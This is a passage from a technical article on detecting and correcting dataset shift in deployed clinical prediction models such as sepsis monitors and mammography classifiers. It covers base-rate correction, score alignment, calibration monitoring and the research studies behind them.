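| Changed definition | 100 | 25 | 23% | 0.2% | 92% | 7.9% |

Under covariate shift, the monitor's probabilities are still exactly right, but staff must answer 280 alarms instead of 100. The covariate shift has also more than doubled the base rate, so a higher base rate does not prove that a base-rate shift has occurred. A site can identify a base-rate shift by checking that the last two columns match those of the training hospital.

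In the concept-shift row, many septic patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart, and more of the other patients have a fast pulse for harmless reasons. There are as many fast pulses and as many sepsis cases as in training, but half as many alarms are correct.

Under changed measurement, the hospital's bedside devices read slightly too high. The patients are the same, and so is the relation between their true pulse and sepsis, but the relation between their recorded pulse and sepsis has changed. Under changed definition, the hospital has adopted stricter criteria for sepsis, and half of the former cases no longer count. Even the recorded inputs are the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the general form of this case, in which moving the cut-off above which a continuous measurement counts as positive changes both P(Y | X) and P(X | Y).

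The last three rows are all concept shifts by the statistical definitions, but they call for different repairs. The hospital with the faulty devices should fix or replace them, and the hospital with new criteria has to decide which definition its alarms should use. A site may also have several changes at once, which Butler and colleagues consider normal in health care.

### An older population

A common textbook example of covariate shift is a model trained on younger patients that a hospital then uses on older ones. Whether this is actually covariate shift depends on the model's inputs.

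Suppose that in the training hospital a fast pulse meant a 30% risk of sepsis for patients under 65 and a 70% risk for older ones, and that three-quarters of the patients with a fast pulse were under 65. The average risk was then 40%. At a new hospital only a quarter of them are under 65. A model that takes both pulse and age as inputs has nothing to unlearn, because 30% and 70% are still right. For this model the change is a covariate shift. A model that takes only the pulse should now give a risk of 60% and still gives 40%, so for this model the change is a concept shift. The general formula is

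Q(Y | pulse) = sum over age groups of P(Y | pulse, age) × Q(age | pulse).

Patients with a given pulse reading now have a different mix of ages, which the model can't see, but the biology is the same. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on the model's inputs as well as the two populations, so adding or removing an input can change the diagnosis. The second version of Epic's sepsis model takes age as an input, which should protect it from this problem to the extent that it learned the effect of age correctly.

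Age is easy to add to a model, but other hidden variables may not be recorded. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that a change in one unobserved variable that influences both inputs and outcome can produce covariate shift, base-rate shift and concept shift at once. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) makes the same point about unobserved confounders. In the regression experiments in *When Shift Happens*, adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments. A site that suspects such a variable should therefore look for recorded data that can stand in for it, such as a prescription list to identify patients on beta blockers.

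Researchers disagree on how to classify a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, and the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treat it as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues put it in their fourth kind. The covariate label is correct only if a given image carries the same risk whichever scanner produced it. The pulse monitor doesn't meet this condition, because a recorded pulse of 112 comes from a slower heart on the new device than on the old one. For images, the condition may hold only because no image from the new scanner resembles one from the old. The training data then contain no information about the risk attached to the new images, and the model has to extrapolate.

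### Why the cause matters

Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there are distributed differently, so investigators try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to training cases resembling the new ones, but it barely helps. They then discover that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so they should have calibrated the measurements instead.

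The paper proposes drawing the process that generated the data before choosing a correction. Circles stand for variables, and arrows run from causes to effects. A square stands for the site, and an arrow from the square to a variable means the variable's distribution can differ between sites. In the pulse example, the arrow from the square points to the recorded pulse if the device is new, to age if the population is older, and to the recorded outcome if the definition is new. All three changes can alter P(Y | X), so the statistical label alone would not distinguish them.

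Two of the paper's cases show how much the repair can depend on the diagram. In the first, a model predicts whether dementia will become severe within two years, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has been prescribed the Alzheimer's drug donepezil. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes it early, the same model will predict severe dementia far too often. Removing the prescription from the inputs makes the model somewhat less accurate at the first clinic but safer to use at others.

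The other case concerns readmission for heart failure at a specialized hospital with strict admission rules. In this example, severe asthma and heart failure are independent in the general population, but either can get a patient admitted. Admitted patients without asthma therefore have worse heart failure on average than those with it, so a model trained there will learn that asthma protects against readmission. The association weakens at a community hospital that admits people more freely. To correct for this selection effect, the developer needs data on the patients the first hospital did not admit. Reweighting the admitted patients by age or sex cannot replace that data.

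Causal direction also affects which assumption is plausible. If the disease causes the inputs, such as symptoms, a change in its frequency may well leave P(X | Y) unchanged. If the inputs are risk factors that cause the disease, a stable P(Y | X) is more plausible. The imaging survey follows an older taxonomy that uses the term covariate shift only in this second case. A sepsis monitor uses both risk factors, such as age, and effects of the disease, such as laboratory results, so neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

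These examples are hypothetical, and Butler and colleagues concede that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the source of a shift matters. It uses public data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. In one simulation, more of the users listened little. In another, the database step that matches users to their listening records (a join) failed, which set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. Both changes lower the average recorded activity, but only the first raises the true rate of departures.

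The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score on the changed data without using the new outcomes. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport, which pairs each new case with an old one and keeps the old outcome, assumes that only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What had changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
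|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than doing nothing when its assumption failed. When both changes were present, doing nothing was best. The faults were artificial, so the exact errors matter less than the reversal between the first two rows. The inputs alone did not show which row applied, but pipeline records would have shown it, such as a log of how many users the join failed to match.

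### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Changed definitions are easy to study on real patients, because researchers can apply several definitions to the same records. Dutta and colleagues did this with the locally trained sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. The model learned from Sepsis-3, the usual research definition. SEP-1, which is used for hospital quality reporting in the United States, combines signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), a public health surveillance definition, requires a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction.

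| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among 198,494 encounters | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Cases in patients seen only in the emergency department | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 between definitions, even though the hospital, patients and model stayed the same. It varied almost as much across the four health systems that tuned the same product, but those four all used the same definition, so the choice of definition does not explain their differences.

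According to the paper's summary, performance was highest for Sepsis-3. That is true of precision (positive predictive value), but the AUROC was highest for SEP-1. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of sensitivity, and a random ranking scores about the base rate. This favors Sepsis-3, which has the highest base rate. The model's area under this curve was about 8 times the base rate for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE.

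The model ranked SEP-1 cases better than the ones it had trained on, probably because SEP-1 picks out patients who are more obviously ill. About 22% of them died in the hospital, against 19% of the ASE cases. The comparison also does not fully isolate the change in definition, because the two definitions date the onset of sepsis differently and the researchers used only scores from before onset.

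At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, the median alarm also came earlier under Sepsis-3 (3.4 hours before onset) than under ASE (1.4 hours). A hospital therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can tell whether its monitor has become less accurate or whether the alarms come early enough to be useful.

### Testing whether anything has changed

A site without outcome data can still compare its inputs, or the model's scores, with those from the training data. A two-sample test measures the difference between the two sets and estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

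A common test for comparing scores is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Images need more preparation, so Roschewitz and colleagues first use a neural network to reduce each image to a shorter list of features. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two sets of feature lists, and shuffle the images between the sets many times to see how large that distance would be by chance.

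The two tests are better at detecting different kinds of shift. In a set of Spanish chest X-rays, the researchers raised the share of pneumonia cases from 4% to 20%, changed the mix of men and women, or changed the mix of scanners. With 1,000 images, the feature test detected the changes in sex and scanner every time but the change in pneumonia only 65% of the time. The score test was better at detecting the change in pneumonia and worse at detecting the other two. This is expected, since a good pneumonia model's scores should depend on pneumonia and very little on the make of the scanner. Running both tests brought detection close to 100% across the three changes.

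The dashi library compares many sites at once. It measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between each pair of sites' distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It then draws a map on which similar sites lie close together, and computes the overall spread and how far each site lies from the rest. Before switching on a shared monitor, a hospital group could use the map to find the hospital whose records look least like the others. If outcomes are available, the library can also compare P(X | Y) between sites, which is needed to identify a base-rate shift.

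Another part of dashi trains a model on each site's data and tests it on every other site's data, which shows whether relationships learned at one site hold at another. The library trains its own tree models for this test, so a poor result may indicate a shift in the data but doesn't measure how well the hospital's own monitor performs.

### Naming the shift without outcomes

In the pulse example, a test on inputs would detect the covariate shift, the base-rate shift and the changed measurement, because the number of fast pulses rose in all three. It could not tell them apart. If the hospital assumed a base-rate shift, it could solve

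Q(X) = q × P(X | Y = 1) + (1 − q) × P(X | Y = 0)

for the unknown base rate q. With 137 fast pulses the answer is 10%, which is correct. With the 280 fast pulses of the covariate shift, the answer is 29%, though the true base rate is 12%. With the faulty devices it is 16%, though the true base rate is still 5%.

Richer inputs make it possible to check the assumption. If a base-rate shift is the only change, some value of q must reproduce the entire distribution of inputs, down to details such as contrast and body shape in an X-ray. The method that Roschewitz and colleagues presented in 2025 at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, uses this fact. It works as follows:

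1. Run the score test and the feature test. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate the site's base rate from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the labeled reference images so that they have the same base rate.
4. Compare features again. If the difference has gone, the method attributes it to base-rate shift alone.
5. If a difference in features remains, covariate shift is present. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, the site has both kinds of shift. Otherwise it has covariate shift only.

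The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. With 500 images, or 250 breast examinations of four images each, it identified base-rate shifts correctly 91% of the time on average and covariate shifts 87% of the time. When the base rate and the mix of men and women changed together, it was correct 75% of the time.

These are good results for a method that needs no outcomes from the site, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling existing collections, and the method had to choose among only the kinds they had created. It has no category for concept shift, so if faulty equipment changed both the images and the risk that a given image carries, the method would still report covariate shift. It also cannot separate a new scanner from a new population. The researchers suggest that a site use other records for this, such as the patients' sex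 and the scanner's model. Step 2 is also weak because estimating a base rate from scores assumes that event and non-event cases look the same as before, which is uncertain when the kind of shift is unknown.

### Shifts that do no harm

A site can learn little about a model's accuracy from a significant test result. In the pulse example, the covariate shift nearly tripled the number of alarms without making any probability wrong, and the base-rate shift raised the share of correct alarms from 40% to 58%. Large samples can also make trivial differences significant. If two hospitals each had 100,000 patients, a difference between 10.0% and 10.5% in the share with a fast pulse would be highly significant but too small for any clinician to notice.

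A site therefore needs to define what it regards as harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model's expected loss (its average error under a chosen penalty) rises too far above its level in the original conditions, regardless of how much the inputs have changed.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, propose a test to detect harmful shifts without outcomes for the new cases. It applies to a recent type of model that makes predictions from a table of labeled examples without further training. The test briefly adjusts the model's last layer to make it contradict its original predictions on the new cases while still giving the right answers on a set of labeled old ones. If the new cases resemble the old, these aims conflict and the errors on the old cases stay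 high. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the aims conflict less and the errors fall, so an unusually low error triggers an alarm. On 14 data sets, the test matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and had the best balance on harmless ones.

Those results are more persuasive than the theory behind them. The proof that the test works covers only extreme shifts, and it relies on a condition that failed on all ten data sets where the researchers checked it. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only when the settings are chosen in advance, but for the main comparison the researchers chose the learning rate with the help of data they already knew to be shifted.

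### What inputs cannot show

No test of this kind can detect the concept shift in the table. That hospital has 100 patients with a fast pulse and 900 without, as in training, and the monitor's scores depend only on whether the pulse is fast. Any statistic the site calculates from inputs or scores will therefore have the same distribution before and after the change. A more sensitive test or a larger sample cannot help, because a site needs outcomes to distinguish two hospitals with the same P(X) and different P(Y | X).

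*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in simulations of two kinds of risk decision. Under pure concept shift, none of its label-free measures changed at all in any time window. This result was almost inevitable, but it is a useful reminder that a dashboard that shows no change does not prove that a model still works.

Explanations of a model's predictions have the same limit. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) studies SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In one experiment, the outcome first depended on X₁² × X₂ and then on X₁ × X₂², with the inputs unchanged. SHAP values revealed the difference only when the researchers compared two models, one of them fitted to the new outcomes.

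Concept shifts often change the inputs too, so a test on the inputs may detect them. The site will then know that something has changed, but the inputs alone can't show whether the risk has changed, or by how much. Until somebody checks outcomes, calling the change a covariate shift is an assumption.

### Checking calibration as outcomes arrive

Outcomes usually arrive one at a time, and a hospital that tests them repeatedly will accumulate false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated daily on fresh data, would raise about 18 false alarms a year for a model that had not changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

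PITMonitor starts with the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model assigned to values no higher than the one that occurred. If a model predicts a blood pressure of 120 with a standard deviation of 10 and the actual value is 130, the PIT is 0.84. For a calibrated model, PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all the earlier ones. As long as calibration stays the same, every rank is equally likely.

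The method then treats the ranks as a betting game. It divides the possible relative ranks into 100 ranges and bets more on those in which earlier ranks have concentrated. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and cannot be expected to make money. If calibration has changed, the ranks cluster and the winnings grow. Since the date of the change is unknown, the method spreads its initial stake over all possible starting dates and updates the total M with each outcome:

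M(t) = e(t) × [M(t − 1) + 1/(t(t + 1))],

where M(0) = 0 and e(t) is the payoff per unit bet on outcome t. An alarm follows when M reaches 20. A gambler who starts with one unit and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, which gives the lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 outcomes for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. An older method, ADWIN, did better in this experiment, with 0.9% false alarms and delays of 27, 27 and 115 outcomes for the same three kinds of change. However, ADWIN has no guarantee that its false-alarm rate stays low on a longer stream.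 Several other standard methods raised false alarms in over 90% of the streams.

PITMonitor's main limitation at a new site is that it detects only changes in calibration. It would not flag a model that was badly calibrated on its first day there and stayed that way, so the hospital has to check the initial calibration separately. PITMonitor also reacts to improvements, and it may respond slowly to a change that follows a long stable period. Farran tested it on a model that predicts a number, whereas most alarms concern a yes-or-no event. For values that are not continuous, Farran suggests breaking ties at random but does not test this.

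### Telling the shifts apart with outcomes

An alarm from PITMonitor does not identify the kind of shift, but the outcomes that triggered it can help. In the pulse example, outcomes for 100 patients with a fast pulse could be enough for a hospital to distinguish the predicted sepsis rate of 40% from the 27% that results from faulty devices. Confirming the fall from 1.1% to 0.2% among the other patients would require outcomes for around a thousand of them.

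If the risk for each input matches the model's prediction, the hospital has a covariate shift. If septic and non-septic patients each resemble their counterparts in the training data, it has a base-rate shift. If neither holds, more outcomes of the same kind won't identify the cause, so the hospital has to investigate how it produced the data. It can measure the same patients with the old and new devices, apply both definitions to the same records, or check whether a missing input such as age or medication accounts for the difference.

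## Correcting scores without local labels

A new site usually has thousands of scored cases before it has confirmed outcomes for more than a few. Several corrections use only those scores, replacing the missing outcomes with an assumption about what has changed. Of the two main kinds, base-rate correction assumes that event and non-event cases look as they did before and only their proportions differ. The other, prediction alignment, assumes that the proportions are the same and that something, such as a new scanner, has distorted the scores.

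### The base-rate correction

A base-rate shift, as the previous section showed, multiplies every case's odds by the site's base-rate odds divided by the training ones. On a logarithmic scale this means subtracting the log-odds of the old base rate and adding those of the new one:

log-odds(corrected probability) = log-odds(score) − log-odds(training base rate) + log-odds(site base rate).

Suppose the training base rate was 10% and the site's is 26.7%. Their log-odds are −2.20 and −1.01, so every score goes up by 1.19 on the log-odds scale. A score of 5% becomes 15%, 20% becomes 45%, and 50% becomes 77%. The order of the cases stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

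The formula requires a score that was a correct probability in the training data, so a site can't enter an Epic sepsis score of 30 as if it were 30%. It also requires the base rate of the cases the model learned from, which may not match any real hospital's. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, in which researchers select equal numbers of people with and without a disease, making the training base rate 50%. Where 2% of patients have the disease, a score of 90% from such a model corresponds to a risk of about 16%.

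### Estimating the base rate from the number of alarms

Some sites know their base rate from a disease registry or a laboratory's yearly counts. Others have to estimate it from unlabeled cases.

Take a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. At its original site the base rate was 10%, so it raised an alarm on 12.5% of cases (8% right alarms and 4.5% false ones). At a new site it raises an alarm on 25%. If only the base rate q has changed, then

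0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.25,

which gives q = (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 26.7%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any number of classes, a method called black-box shift estimation. The method uses the confusion matrix C, which records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurred in labeled data from the original site. If μ lists how often the model predicts each class at the new site, then μ = Cw, where w lists each true class's ratio of new to old frequency. Inverting C gives w = C⁻¹μ.

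The method requires that only the base rates differ between the training data and the site, that the training data include every class that occurs at the site, and that the model's confusion matrix be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means only that the monitor must flag event and non-event cases at different rates. The scores need not be calibrated, because the method uses only the model's decisions and its known error rates.

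Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. It was trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, and in January it flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true January rate is higher than 5%. If the model detects 60% of cases and has few false positives, the formula gives a true rate of about 8%.

The correction's error has a proven bound, which shrinks as the labeled and unlabeled samples grow and increases when the model separates the classes poorly. Poor separation increases the error because the two-class formula divides by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. That difference is 0.75 for the monitor above, but it would be 0.20 for one with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so any error in the measured alarm rate would be multiplied by five.

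Rare events are a harder problem because most alarms are then false, and a small change in the false-positive rate can look like a large change in the base rate. A larger sample would not reduce this error. If the true base rate is 1% and the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 5.5%, the formula gives an estimate of 1.7%. With the same rise and a base rate of 0.05%, OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thinking, it gives 0.72%, about 14 times the true rate.

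### Estimating the base rate from the scores

Counting alarms discards the difference between a score just above the threshold and one near 100%. Saerens and colleagues use the scores themselves, with a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. Start with the training base rate as the estimate for the site.
2. Correct every score at the site with the formula above, using the current estimate.
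3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The doubled-alarm example can be worked through by hand if the monitor gives only two scores. At the original site, 64% of cases with an alarm and 2.3% of the others were event cases, so those are the monitor's calibrated scores. At the new site, a quarter of cases have the higher score, and the average is 17.7%. Correcting both scores for a base rate of 17.7% raises the average to 22.6%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 24.9%, 25.9% and 26.4%, and the estimate settles at 26.7%, the same as the earlier method's answer. The agreement is not evidence that the base rate has risen, because both methods assume that only the base rate has changed.

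Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different base rates. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True base rate | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true base rate |
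|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

EM recovered most of the accuracy that the true base rate would have given. Its estimates of the base rate were too close to 50%, and the confusion-matrix estimates were even closer. The gap between the methods probably comes partly from the network's error rates, which the researchers measured on the training cases, where a network usually makes fewer mistakes. A network that is wrong about 10% of the time in each class will flag about 18% of cases when the true rate is 10%. The confusion-matrix method returned 18.1%, as though there were almost no errors to correct. A site should therefore use error rates from labeled cases that the model did not train on.

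EM relies on the scores being close to correct probabilities under the original conditions. If the model is overconfident even under those conditions, EM's estimate will be biased.

Saerens and colleagues also propose testing whether the base rate has changed by comparing how likely the new data are under the old base rate and under the estimated one. The test was significant in every run where the base rate differed from 50% and in none where it was 50%. However, it assumes that only the base rate can change, so distorted scores could also make it significant.

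### A test at four hospitals

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of the correction on real hospitals. Its models predict, before the laboratory result arrives, whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. They are prescribing aids, not monitors, but the base rate of antibiotic resistance also differs between hospitals. The web application lets a hospital enter its resistance rate, for example from its antibiogram (a summary of how often local bacteria resist each drug), and corrects the predictions with the log-odds formula.

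To test this, the researchers trained models on data from three of four American academic medical centers, recalibrated them on held-out cases from those three, and applied them to the fourth. Each center took a turn as the new site, which gave 20 combinations of site and model. The researchers measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across ten score ranges.

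| Combinations | Number | Error before | Error after | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate at least 3 points from training | 5 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 15 |

The correction helped most where the base rate differed most, as expected. But three-quarters of the average error remained, and a quarter of the combinations did not improve. Differences in base rate therefore caused only part of the error at a new hospital.

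Even these gains are optimistic, because Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the actual resistance rate among the test cases, while a real hospital would have to rely on an earlier antibiogram. They also simulated a resistance rate of 40% by resampling the cases, and the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. That larger gain is weaker evidence, because resampling left the scores of resistant and susceptible cases unchanged, which made the formula's assumption true.

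### Matching the old distribution of scores

A new scanner can change every score while the patients stay the same. For this situation, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose unsupervised prediction alignment. It takes a reference set of scores from the original site and an alignment set from the new one, and works as follows:

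1. Calculate the cumulative distribution of each set, which gives the percentile of every score.
2. Match each score in the alignment set to the reference score at the same percentile.
3. Convert every later score from the new site in the same way, interpolating between the matched points.

If the 90th percentile score is 0.6 on the new scanner and was 0.4 on the old one, the method turns 0.6 into 0.4. The alarm threshold stays the same, but the share of cases above it returns to what it was at the original site.

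The researchers trained a network to find breast cancer on mammograms and set its threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanners, at the point where sensitivity equaled specificity. On images from three other manufacturers, the AUROC was about 0.89 each time, so the network still ranked cases well, but sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced at that threshold. Alignment largely restored the balance. As few as 250 unlabeled cases from the new scanner were enough, which a busy screening site can collect in days.

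How much this helped depends on the measure. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 0 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test.

| Scanner | Country | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | United Kingdom | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | United Kingdom | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment corrected the old threshold's severe failure on the Giotto images. On images from the other two scanners, and on tissue slides from two new hospitals, alignment raised either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other, without increasing their sum. A site that had good reason to choose its original balance between the two would still want this change.

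Alignment also restores the original scores' miscalibration. The expected calibration error was 0.13 on the reference images, 0.29 on the new scanner and 0.14 after alignment. Alignment roughly halved the error, but an average of 14 percentage points is still very large when about 2% of images show cancer. The network was trained on a collection in which 22.7% of images showed cancer, which may explain much of the remaining error.

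The method assumes that the AUROC has not fallen and that the base rate is roughly the same. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that an automated version might be applied to the wrong kind of shift. The researchers replied that a hospital should also monitor its patient population, and could wait a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it so that someone could look for other causes. The referee also asked how they knew that scanners alone had caused the shifts, since the images came from two countries. The researchers conceded that the populations might differ in other ways. The only scanner with a large gain was also the only one from Hungary, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the population.

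At another referee's suggestion, the researchers applied alignment to tissue slides on which only the base rate had changed. The more the base rate changed, the more the method altered the scores. They present this as a way to detect base-rate shift, but it also confirms the first referee's concern, because the method changed scores that nothing had distorted.

This mistake does little harm in screening for rare cancers. If sensitivity and specificity are both 82%, a rise in the base rate from 2% to 4% increases the share of flagged images only from about 19% to 21%, so there is little change for alignment to remove. The harm is much greater when events make up a large share of the alarms.

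Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference set to match a site's new base rate, if it is known, before aligning the scores. Their later method for identifying shifts resamples in the same way but has to estimate the base rate from the model's outputs, which a new scanner may have distorted.

### Twice as many alarms

The monitor whose alarm rate rose from 12.5% to 25% of cases shows how much depends on the assumption. A rise in the base rate from 10% to 26.7% would explain the change. So would a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 18.9% with the base rate still at 10%, since 0.80 × 10% + 0.189 × 90% is also 25%. Each column below describes 1,000 cases.

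| | Base rate has risen | False-positive rate has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Event cases | 267 | 100 |
| Right alarms | 213 | 80 |
| False alarms | 37 | 170 |
| Share of alarms right | 85% | 32% |
| Appropriate response | Raise the probabilities (0.50 becomes 0.77) | Reduce the alarms |

A site that chooses the wrong explanation makes its monitor worse. If the base rate has risen and the site aligns the scores, only the 125 highest-scoring cases will still trigger alarms. At least 88 of the 125 suppressed alarms would have been correct, and sensitivity falls from 80% to at most 47%. If the false-positive rate has risen and the site applies the base-rate correction, staff will see higher probabilities beside alarms that are mostly false. With a threshold fixed at a probability of 50%, the monitor would also start to flag cases that originally scored only 23%.

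Alignment may not correct the scores even when the cause of the shift has been correctly identified. If a new device has raised everyone's scores without changing their order, both sensitivity and the false-positive rate will have risen, and alignment can return them to their old values. In the table, sensitivity is still 80% while false positives have almost quadrupled. This suggests that some non-event cases now rank above event cases, and alignment can't correct that order.

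The number of alarms cannot show whether sepsis has become more common or the measurements have changed, and the full distribution of scores may not either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a faulty laboratory analyzer makes 167 of the other 900 look exactly like patients who have it. The monitor will then give 267 patients the scores typical of sepsis and 733 the scores typical of its absence. A real rise in the base rate to 26.7% would produce the same scores, so EM, black-box shift estimation and any test on the scores would give identical results in both situations.

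A mismatch between the expected and observed flag rates is more informative than a match. Suppose the monitor had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20% at a lower threshold. With a base rate of 26.7%, it should flag 40% of cases at that threshold. If it flags 55%, a change in the base rate cannot be the whole explanation. If it flags 40%, the site still needs evidence beyond the scores, such as the analyzer's maintenance log or the outcomes of a few alarms. Among 20 randomly chosen alarms, about 17 would be correct if the base rate had risen, and about 6 if false positives had risen instead.

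### A threshold that failed on new videos

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) provides an extreme case, a monitor for a video-language model that answers questions about videos. The monitor is a linear classifier that uses the model's internal activations to detect whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin trained it on one collection of videos and applied it unchanged to 3,913 short windows from 42 videos in another.

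The classifier still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a classifier fitted to the new collection. With its existing threshold, however, it labeled 99.3% of the windows as containing the evidence, and only 13.8% of its decisions were correct. A threshold chosen on the new collection raised accuracy to 86.8%.

These figures imply that only about 14% of the windows contained the evidence. Black-box shift estimation would have put the share near 100%, because the classifier flagged 99.3% of the windows. If the classifier's sensitivity on the original videos was below 99.3%, the estimate would exceed 100%. The user could tell from an impossible value that more than the base rate had changed, but capping it at 100% and applying the correction would push the scores further in the wrong direction. Alignment would have reduced the flag rate to that of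 the original collection, which is right only if evidence was equally common in both collections, and nobody can check that from the scores.

Ben-Ami and colleagues instead used labeled outcomes to correct the threshold. Refitting it on eight videos from the new collection, without changing the classifier, brought accuracy to 86.5%. But labeling every window as lacking the evidence would have been right about 86% of the time, and they report that even the best possible threshold beats this constant answer by at most 2.8 percentage points. A few labels stopped the false alarms but did not make the classifier's yes-or-no decisions much more accurate than a guess based on the base rate alone.

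## Recalibrating probabilities with local labels

Local labels are cases from the site whose true outcomes are known. With enough of them, a site can measure the error in a model's probabilities instead of assuming what caused it. The standard methods convert the model's probability p into a new probability p′ without changing the model. They differ mainly in how many parameters the site must estimate. Each extra parameter can correct another kind of error, but it also makes the result more sensitive to random variation in the labeled cases.

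| Method | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | a + log-odds(p) | 1 | All odds too high or too low by the same factor |
| Temperature scaling | log-odds(p) ÷ T | 1 | Probabilities too far from 50% or too close to it |
| Intercept and slope | a + b × log-odds(p) | 2 | Both of the above |
| Isotonic regression | Any rising staircase | As many as the data produce | Any distortion that keeps cases in order |

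### One number for the whole site

Adding a constant a to every log-odds multiplies the odds of the event by e^a. The base-rate correction also does this, but here the site estimates a from outcomes. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes the usual way to estimate it, a logistic regression that keeps the coefficient on the old log-odds at 1 and fits only the intercept. With the fitted constant, the probabilities for the labeled cases sum to the number of events among them.

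This correction can be large. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in the hospital for more than 12 days after surgeons repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm from inside the vessel. The team built the model on 556 patients at one hospital in Guangxi, China, and tested it on 232 at another. The AUROC hardly changed, at 0.971 in the first hospital and 0.958 in the second, but the model underestimated the risk at the second hospital, with a calibration intercept of 1.633.

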